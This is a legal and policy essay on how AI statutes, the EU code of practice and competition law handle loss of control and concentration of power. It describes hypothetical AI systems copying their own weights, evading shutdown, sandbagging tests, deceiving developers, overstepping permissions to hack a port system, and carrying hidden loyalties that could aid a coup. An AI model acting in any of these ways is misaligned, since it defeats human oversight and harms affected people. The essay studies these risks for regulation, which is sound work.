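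The other difficulty is that biosecurity law usually applies late, when someone tries to obtain or use material, which leaves one or two chances to stop them. If a supplier makes a mistake, the next safeguard may be the police. A developer that finds a dangerous capability before releasing a model can stop thousands of people from using it, including those who would never place a suspicious order. The developer cannot do this after publishing an open-weight model, and no DNA supplier has the information or authority to do it instead.

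Biosecurity law and AI statutes also cover companies that hold different information about the same customer. A DNA supplier sees the customer's name, address and order but not their conversations with an AI model, while the model's developer may see months of questions without knowing what the customer received. Under NSTM-6, verified screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. SB 53 doesn't give frontier developers a similar duty to report what they know about the customer, so an investigator could receive an ambiguous DNA order without ever seeing the questions that would clarify its purpose.

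## Loss of control in AI statutes and in general law

Biosecurity law can restrict dangerous materials and punish attackers. These methods work poorly for loss of control because the source of danger is a commercial product whose developer normally wants it to obey. Most of the specific rules are therefore in the frontier-model laws and the EU's code of practice. These texts differ in how they define loss of control and in whether it must injure someone before the developer has to report it.

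### How three texts describe the risk

California's SB 53 refers to loss of control in two phrases that it does not define. In the text AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and reportable incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Both phrases fit an agent that ignores an order to stop. It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that a user tricks into dropping its developer's safety rules. The model no longer obeys the developer, but it does what the user wants, and it seems more natural to say that the user evaded the developer's control than that the model did.

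The words "or user" matter for open-weight models. A developer has little control over a model after publishing its weights, but a downloaded copy can still evade the control of the person running it.

The EU's code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the code, lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model creating or improving other AI systems by itself. This definition concerns what people can do, so it can apply before anything goes wrong. Suppose a model shuts down on command in 98 of 100 tests. Its developer cannot reliably shut it down, and would have to assess that risk under the code even if the model had never escaped human control. Under SB 53, the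 developer would have to address the risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 treats human control as a general principle. China Daily (2025) reports that preventing loss of control is new in this version and quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the change a "major leap". Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) attributes the framework to the country's most influential AI standards body. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. These are only recommendations, though a standards body is well placed to turn them into firmer rules.

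| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Voluntary, but a way to meet a binding duty | Guidance |
| What the developer must measure | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, against its own thresholds | Capabilities and tendencies, with state-of-the-art tests | Nothing compulsory |
| What triggers a duty | Releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company; a critical safety incident | Stages of development, release, material changes, serious incidents | Nothing compulsory |
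| Must harm occur first? | Not for assessment; for incident reports, yes, unless the model deceived its developer | Not for assessment; for incident reports, usually, but not if a model copies its own weights | No duty to report |

### Testing whether people can stop a model

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests. The EU's code is more specific and lists capabilities that may create a risk, including evading human oversight, self-replication and recognising when the model is being tested. It also lists tendencies, such as "colluding" with other AI systems and harmful resistance to a change of goals. The distinction between capabilities and tendencies is important because a model may be able to evade oversight but never try to, or may try often and fail.

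Signatories must give their testers enough time, usually at least 20 business days, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also try to prevent sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already found safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it.

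The code also treats a model as a possible "insider threat", a term companies normally use for a disgruntled employee or a spy. Developers must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model transfers its own weights elsewhere.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the most direct requirement that people be able to stop an AI system. Whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027. It applies to finished products in sensitive fields, such as recruitment software, so a frontier model is not covered merely because it is powerful. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that has not been enacted, would have the government evaluate models for "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control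 scenarios", according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their best models for some time before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

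Companies may find it harder to control AI systems they use internally than those they release to customers. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to edit code or start training runs. A customer's chatbot has no such access. Outsiders are also much less likely to notice a problem with an internal model, because it has no outside users to complain and no independent researchers to test it.

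SB 53 covers internal use through the developer's framework and the confidential summaries the developer sends to the state. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". If 20 researchers use a model every day to write training code, the developer could call that either extensive use or a small trial. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it only uses internally.

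New York's RAISE Act has almost the same provisions on internal use as California's law. New York will learn from the Act's ownership statements which developers it should supervise, but not which models those developers run internally. California has no such list of developers. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither has a way to check them.

Internal models can also change faster than developers are required to report on them. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable. If the developer considers each change minor, it has no duty to disclose anything before its next regular summary.

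The federal bill would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its ban on deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. Officials would also need to know an internal model existed before they could ask for it.

The EU AI Act never clearly states whether it covers internal use. Pistillo argues that it usually does, in four steps:

1. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system "into service" in the EU, and the definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for one's own use.
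2. For general-purpose models the Act refers only to "placing on the market", which would seem to leave out a model that nobody outside the company can use.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service.
4. A model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, and adding these normally makes it part of an AI system.

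The best argument against this reading is also in Recital 97, which exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the exemption probably does not help the developers of the most capable models. The Commission's guidelines also support Pistillo, since they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. Under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a modest internal tool built on a narrow model but not a far more capable agent in the same office.

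Geography is a bigger obstacle, because it is hard to say that a developer has put a model into service in the EU if only staff in San Francisco use it. The Act does cover foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, and Pistillo suggests this could include research results that a company sends to its European staff. No court has ruled on any of these points.

It is also uncertain what the AI Office would learn about purely internal models. Kwon and Casper conclude that it mainly receives the developer's general safety framework, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. But they also accept the argument from Recital 97 that most internal models count as being on the market. If so, the detailed report should be due for those models too.

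### AI systems that help build their successors

AI research is an especially sensitive internal use of AI models. Companies already use them to write training code and analyse experiments, and OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If AI systems did most of this work, each generation could help build a more capable one, and people might lose the ability to understand or check the results.

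The EU's code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and its description of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models autonomously. A signatory's model report must explain how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of AI.

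SB 53 does not mention automated research, so a developer has to address it only as one kind of internal use that might lead to a catastrophe. The law requires a review of safeguards for release or extensive internal use, but not before a developer starts training a successor model. The code handles this better because it requires lighter tests at chosen points during development.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific ...". A developer might argue that this covers automated AI research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research and only scientific research is fully exempt. Product-oriented research is exempt only until the system goes into service, and he thinks service inside the company counts.

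He borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to separate the two kinds of research. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while research to develop a product can take place at full industrial scale. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it in isolation would be exempt, but an agent that improves the training of the company's next commercial model would not.

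The analogy is reasonable but not decisive. Scientific research is a much broader category under the GDPR, where it includes technological development and privately funded work, so a developer would prefer that comparison. Still, the word "sole" in Article 2(6) makes the exemption hard to claim for a general-purpose model that the developer also sells.

Even where these texts apply, they mostly require assessment and description. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a person to approve each change an AI system proposes to its successor's training.

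### Failures caught before harm

Suppose an AI agent used inside a company copies its weights to an outside server. An engineer notices and deletes the copy an hour later, before it harms anyone.

Under SB 53, the developer may not have to report the agent's escape, because only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The developer might have to report it if the agent concealed that it copied the weights, but would not if the agent copied them openly and the logs recorded every step.

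The law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception is fairly narrow. A test of hacking skills is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so such deception during the test could still be a reportable incident.

SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not fill the gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an escaped model is about to hurt someone for the first time, its escape may not yet count as a critical safety incident, unless the model used deception.

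The EU's code covers the escape much more clearly. If a model transfers its own weights out of secure storage, the code counts this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. This goes further than the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that it need not report an escape that causes no such harm.

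If a firewall had blocked the transfer, the event would be what the code calls a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code does not require a separate report of a near miss. A signatory must consider it when assessing risks, and if it seriously undermines the case that the model is safe, the signatory must update its model report and give the AI Office the new version. The signatory decides whether the near miss is that serious. European aviation law is stricter and requires pilots to report near-collisions within 72 hours.

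### Suing over what an agent did

General law applies to some harms that the AI statutes don't cover. Suppose a logistics company buys an AI agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's frontier model. The logistics company tells the agent to reduce delays at a port. The agent breaks into the port's scheduling system and moves a crane, which injures a worker.

The worker could sue any of the three companies for negligence. He would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, that this caused his injury, and that the kind of harm was foreseeable. The frontier-model laws might help him show foreseeability. If the developer's published safety assessment warned that the model sometimes broke into other systems, the developer would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

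It is harder to say what reasonable care would have been. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent stays within its instructions. A developer could show that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors, which would help but would not settle the case, because a court can find that a whole industry was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm partly because the boats had no working radios, although most tugs did not carry them.

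The three companies would probably blame each other. The developer could cite the software firm's permissions, the software firm could cite the customer's vague instruction, and the customer could say it had no means of inspecting the model. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that its own conduct caused it.

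Product liability avoids some of this difficulty, because an injured person generally has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Developers generally have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member countries can restrict this defence.

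The directive would help the injured worker more than the port, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. In the United States, product liability applies mainly to companies that sell or distribute products, so it may not cover an agent that was never for sale and escapes from its developer's offices.

These claims also arise only after someone is injured. A court can award the worker compensation, but in the example of the copied weights nobody has an injury to sue over. After a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. The prospect of being sued may still make developers more careful, especially if their insurers start asking how they test their models.

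### Computer crime without a criminal

If a human employee had broken into the port's system, prosecutors would probably have a straightforward case. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the offender knew the access was unauthorised.

The agent is not a legal person, so the state cannot prosecute it. The manager who gave the instruction wanted shorter delays and did not know that the agent would break in. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but generally only if an employee had the necessary intent. An AI agent does not count as an employee. The developer's engineers are even less likely to have had that intent, since they may never have heard of the port.

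A manager who sees the break-in in the logs and lets the agent continue, however, may well intend the access from then on. A manager who deliberately avoids reading the logs may also be at risk, because American courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Criminal law therefore gives companies some reason to stop an agent they know is misbehaving, but much less reason to look for misbehaviour they do not suspect.

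SB 53 tries to avoid the problem by classifying a model's conduct as the law would if a human had committed it. This works fairly well for a cyberattack, which the statute lists separately, but less well for murder or theft, because those crimes depend on intent and the text does not explain how to attribute intent to a model. The EU's code instead lists "lawlessness" as a tendency to assess, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have. A tester can look for that pattern without deciding what, if anything, the model intended.

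### No treaty on loss of control

No treaty in force specifically addresses the loss of control over AI systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not mention it, but requires countries that join to have measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That general requirement would cover an uncontrolled system that endangered people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was political and not legally binding.

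International law obliges almost every country to outlaw biological weapons, but no comparable rule prohibits a country from letting a company run an uncontrollable AI model.

A similar treaty on loss of control would be difficult to write. The biological convention can ban agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but the same frontier model may do useful research and later escape. The treaty would have to regulate how developers test, contain and supervise their models, which other countries would find hard to verify. However, no government gains from a model that its own developers cannot control, so governments have a shared interest here that they lack with weapons.

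### Whether the risk is too vague for law

One objection to regulating loss of control is that it is too speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the systems it reviewed were not yet capable of causing loss of control in the strict sense, and experts disagree on the definition. On this view, a vague duty would burden developers without making anyone safer, and officials could apply it to any software error. Words such as "deception" and "power-seeking" may also suggest human motives that a model does not have.

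A law can attach duties to behaviour that engineers can observe, such as a model copying its weights or failing to stop when told to, without predicting a catastrophe or determining the model's goals. The EU's code takes this approach to deception, which it defines as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Neither the code nor SB 53 depends on a catastrophe being likely. The code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and SB 53's findings describe loss of control only as a "concern".

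This reply is convincing for duties to test and report, which cost a large developer fairly little even if the danger proves exaggerated. It is weaker for a ban on developing or releasing a model, because a mistaken ban could cost a great deal and the evidence would come from tests that some models can recognise as tests. There would also be no warning in a model's observable behaviour if it behaved well until its first serious failure.

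SB 53 only partly follows the reply's logic. Its deception category covers observable conduct, but only if that conduct shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Judging this requires the forecast that critics find speculative, and the developer has to make it first. A duty to report every unauthorised transfer of a model's weights, whether or not it caused an injury, would be easier to apply.

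## Concentration of power and the reach of competition law

An AI system that is completely under control can still be dangerous if the person controlling it wants to dominate a market or a country. The rules on loss of control are mostly meant to ensure that people can stop a model, and they rarely specify who those people should be.

Concentration of power can take at least three forms. A company has market dominance when it can raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. It has private influence over government when officials depend on its models, advice or donations. The most extreme form is using AI to seize political power that no election or constitution granted. One form can lead to another; for example, a dominant company has more money to spend on politics. But a competitive market does not rule out a seizure of power, because a president could attempt a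 coup with models from several competing suppliers.

### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could take over a state using future AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, says in its summary, *AI-enabled coups*, that the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, even in established democracies.

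*AI-enabled coups*, a version of the summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak or ignore an illegal order. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could weaken this check.

The simplest way AI could concentrate power is through a workforce loyal to one leader. If a president replaced soldiers and clerks with AI systems that obeyed only him, nobody in the chain of command could refuse his orders. He might do this openly and present it as a way to save money.

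An AI model's loyalty could also be secret. Suppose an executive has a few engineers train a model to favour him whenever it can do so unnoticed. The army tests the model, finds nothing wrong and installs it. If the model later helps train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Davidson and colleagues consider both one project pulling ahead of its competitors and a few people controlling access within the leading project. A group with an internal model a year ahead of everyone else's could use it to plan cyberattacks against defenders who had nothing comparable.

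*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses how someone might use these advantages. They might subvert an existing army, build a private force under AI control, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route is probably the hardest for the law to stop, because each step may look legal when the leader takes it.

The argument is open to several objections. AI systems with the necessary abilities may be a long way off. If several developers reach them at about the same time, nobody will have exclusive access. That would weaken one mechanism but not the others, because neither a hidden loyalty nor an obedient government workforce requires a technical lead. Software also cannot take physical control of government buildings, so a coup would still need soldiers or many armed machines. This objection is strong today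 but will weaken if armies automate.

A coup leader also has to trust his AI systems. If developers cannot reliably control their models, his might fail or act against him. In the LessWrong comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that an attempted coup would make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take power, because the leader could not easily use people to keep them in check. On this view, unreliable models make a coup less likely to benefit its leader but do not make it safer for anyone else.

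Auditors might also discover a hidden loyalty. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This suggests that audits can work if auditors have such access. But the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, and an executive who was hiding a loyalty in a model would probably not allow such an audit.

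A law could address some conduct in advance, such as secretly training a model to serve one person, but none of this establishes how likely an AI-enabled coup is.

### Concentration of power in the AI statutes

California's SB 53 largely leaves out concentration of power, and its definition of catastrophic risk might not cover even a violent coup. Killings by a model fall outside the definition if a human oversees them, and a coup leader who directs his own drones provides that oversight. Hundreds of deaths might therefore not count unless he used something like a biological weapon. A model with a hidden loyalty might not count as evading its developer's control either, because a chief executive who ordered the loyalty could claim that the developer was in control all along.

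SB 53 comes closest to addressing market power with CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers and smaller companies could use. The plan depends on state funding. New York and Illinois will require ownership statements, which may reveal who controls a company but do not limit that control.

The duties in the EU AI Act do not mention concentration of power, but the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", which is broad enough to include a coup or an economy's dependence on one supplier. The risk must also be linked to a model's high-impact capabilities, and this condition is harder to meet. A company might dominate a market because it has cheap chips, an early start or a deal with a phone maker, none of which is a capability of its model. A model's ability to plan a coup or conceal a loyalty fits the definition much better. The Act therefore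 seems more likely to cover the seizure of political power than ordinary market dominance.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports the broader reading. Its Appendix 1.1 includes "risks from concentration of power" among the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible systemic risks. But concentration of power is not one of the four risks in Appendix 1.4 that signatories must always assess.

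A signatory must carry out the full assessment for each of the four compulsory risks, such as CBRN uplift. It must also consider concentration of power when it compiles its list of risks, but it can stop there if it concludes that the risk from its model is not systemic. A developer may reach that conclusion too easily, because otherwise it would have to treat its own success or management as a possible danger.

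The risks that developers must assess include some related harms. The harmful manipulation category would require a developer to assess whether its model could deceive ministers. The loss of control category does not fit a secretly loyal model well, because one person can still direct the model reliably. The code also lists "misalignment with human intent" as a source of risk, but does not specify whose intent.

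### What competition law prohibits

Competition law applies to AI companies as it does to any others. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The Court of Justice normally presumes that a company with at least half of a market is dominant. Dominance is legal, but a dominant company may not charge unfair prices or shut out its rivals, for example by paying customers to avoid them. The European Commission can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

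In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolisation. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a firm violates this section only if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained it, as opposed to growing through a better product, business skill or luck. High prices alone do not break the law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court described the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, as an incentive to innovate.

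These old rules can apply to AI products. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying phone and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The remedies the judge set out in September 2025 also restrict exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini assistant. But the government filed the case in October 2020, and AI chatbots became popular while it was pending.

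Merger control can stop a harmful deal before it closes. The US Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the EU and Britain have similar tests. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, whose technology Nvidia's competitors also used. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Competition authorities have much weaker powers over a company that grows without buying others.

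### A company with 80 percent of a market

Suppose a company sells AI assistants to businesses. It builds a better product than its rivals, buys none of them and signs no exclusive contracts. After six years it makes €8 billion of the market's €10 billion in annual sales, a share of 80 percent.

Lawyers would first argue about how to define the market. If customers could easily switch to ordinary office software, and that software had another €30 billion in sales, the company's share would be only 20 percent and it would probably not be dominant. This example assumes that the authorities accept the narrower market.

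American law would still allow the company to keep its position, and even to double its prices. In the EU, the Commission could examine whether the new prices were unfair, but it would have to show that they were excessive relative to the product's value, which is difficult and rarely done. Neither the US nor the EU could break the company up just because it was large.

If the company protected its position by requiring customers to sign five-year exclusive contracts, it could face a case under Article 102 TFEU or section 2 of the Sherman Act. If it tried to buy its last serious competitor, merger control would apply. Even without abuse, the EU could impose special duties if the assistant qualified under the Digital Markets Act.

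Meanwhile, most government ministries might rely on the company. Its chief executive could hint that the service would get worse if parliament passed a tax he disliked. This would be a serious problem for a democracy, but a competition authority could not solve it unless he also harmed competition or exploited customers.

### The Digital Markets Act and AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses rely on to reach customers. The Commission does not have to prove an abuse first. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users move their data elsewhere and must not rank their own products above their rivals'.

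The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) counts seven gatekeepers and 23 designated services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The services include search engines, app stores and operating systems, but no cloud service or standalone AI chatbot. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the DMA to cover AI and cloud services fully. The Commission decided that the law did not need amending, because the DMA already allows it to designate cloud services and virtual assistants. It is still considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

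Kirkwood (2026) concludes in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing rules instead of expanding them. Critics found the Commission's approach too cautious. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, responded that the Digital Markets Act must adapt to cloud and AI services.

Those rules already affect AI to some extent. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give AI services access to Android and share its search data. A decision followed in July, and chatbots with search functions can now qualify for the data, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission has also discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies to training AI models.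 Separately, it is using ordinary competition law to investigate Google's use of online content for AI and Meta's exclusion of other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp.

The largest change may come in cloud computing, because most AI developers rent computing power from a few companies. Amazon Web Services has about 30 percent of the European market and Microsoft Azure 25 percent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, though neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission saw the companies' AI tools and partnerships as a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud provider.

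Amazon objected that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates cloud services. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini, according to CNA's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*. Microsoft's objection is self-interested but has some merit, because restraining only two of three large suppliers might mainly help the third.

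On 30 November 2026, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that a final Commission decision was likely within weeks and would add new conditions. After designation, the companies would have six months to comply. Easier switching would make an AI developer or a hospital less dependent on one cloud provider, but it would not limit how large that provider could become.

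### Partnerships between AI and cloud companies

A cloud company can gain influence over an AI developer without buying it. In a typical partnership, the cloud company invests billions of dollars, and the developer spends much of the money on the investor's computing services. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

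In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies gained various rights to revenue, consultation and information, and warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers. They did not determine whether any of the partnerships was illegal.

The CMA examined whether several of the partnerships counted as mergers. It decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the legal thresholds and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. After a longer review, it concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. Only Microsoft's deal with Inflection qualified, because Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's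 team and licensed its technology. The CMA cleared that deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

A competition authority that reviews deals one at a time can miss their combined effect, even though each decision may be correct. Four investments might each leave a developer formally independent but together make the whole industry reliant on the same few suppliers.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

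Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The two companies mostly don't compete with each other, but Nvidia could use the website to favour its own chips, for example by making models that run well on a competitor's chips harder to find.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October Reuters report published by NDTV. The questions are part of a wider investigation, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised that Hugging Face will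 keep supporting other companies' chips. The investigation may not lead to any action.

Neither the European Commission nor the CMA seems to have announced a review. EU merger rules depend mainly on turnover, so a deal can escape automatic review if the target is expensive but has low sales. A national authority can sometimes refer such a deal to the Commission. Italy did so with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission approved in December 2024.

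Governments may also be reluctant to act against a company they need. Kirkwood says that inquiries into Nvidia in the United States, Europe and Asia have largely stalled, and argues that governments' ambitions to build AI infrastructure now threaten those inquiries further. If she is right, Nvidia's market power already gives it some political protection.

### Laws on political power

Competition law does little to stop someone from using a model's loyalty to take political power. Constitutional, election, procurement and company law each deal with part of the problem.

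Constitutions divide power so that one person cannot govern alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and he returned them. If he had refused, officials would have had to choose between obeying the president and obeying the court. A president with a loyal AI workforce would depend much less on which one officials chose to obey.

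Criminal law is also written for coups that involve several people. The American offence of seditious conspiracy requires "two or more persons", and an AI system is not a person, so the offence would not cover a leader aided only by AI systems. Prosecutors could still charge that leader with insurrection, but only if the coup failed or someone was still able to arrest him.

Election law limits some of the ways money can buy political influence. American companies may not donate directly to federal candidates, and federal contractors may not contribute to independent campaign groups either. But the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision (2010) allows companies in general to spend unlimited amounts on their own political messages, and a contractor's executives can donate their own money. The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, so the Act's postponed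 duties for high-risk systems will eventually apply to them.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, adds a duty for the largest chatbots. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under it. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to electoral processes and public security by January 2027. This duty could cover answers that systematically favour one party, but it would not cover a secretly loyal model that a ministry used internally.

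Procurement rules can protect the government as a customer. A White House memorandum of April 2025 instructs federal agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one AI supplier, for instance by ensuring that they can move their data. An army could go further and buy from several developers, so that one hidden loyalty could not spread through the whole force. It could also require independent testers to examine the weights and training data, since access to these proved useful in Anthropic's experiment. No general procurement rule appears to require tests for hidden loyalties.

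Company law gives a developer's directors power over its managers. An executive who secretly had a model trained to serve his own interests would probably breach his duty of loyalty to the company, and the board could dismiss him if it found out. Some developers have added further limits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit with a public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board. OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

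These arrangements may be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. Company law also mainly protects shareholders. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and a shareholder normally needs at least 2 percent of the shares to do so. Shareholders who were happy for the company to gain political influence would have no reason to sue.

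### Whether safety rules help the largest developers

Some opponents of AI safety laws argue that the laws concentrate power. Compliance costs do not rise in proportion to revenue, so they hurt small companies most. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 partly because it feared the effect on startups.

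SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its main duties apply only to large developers. The example developer with $50 million in revenue would not have to publish a safety framework. For a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the same $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue and small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies and may exempt them from some reporting.

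The thresholds do not fully spare smaller developers the burden of compliance. More companies will cross the computing threshold as training becomes cheaper, and a growing company takes on several new duties in the year after its revenue passes the limit. Large customers may also demand documents from small developers that the law requires only from large developers.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, so it is also unclear that the largest companies expected strict rules to protect them. The argument that regulation entrenches large companies would be much stronger against a licensing system, in which an official could delay a new competitor's approval, or against broad limits on open-weight models. Those models give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. The disclosure duties in current American state laws seem unlikely to determine who can compete.

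### Whether competition law is enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving concentration of power to competition law alone. Competition authorities know how to define markets and distinguish success from abuse, and courts have tested their methods for decades. An AI regulator with a vague duty to prevent "concentration of power" might punish a company for building the best product or let officials favour its rivals, which would concentrate power in the regulator.

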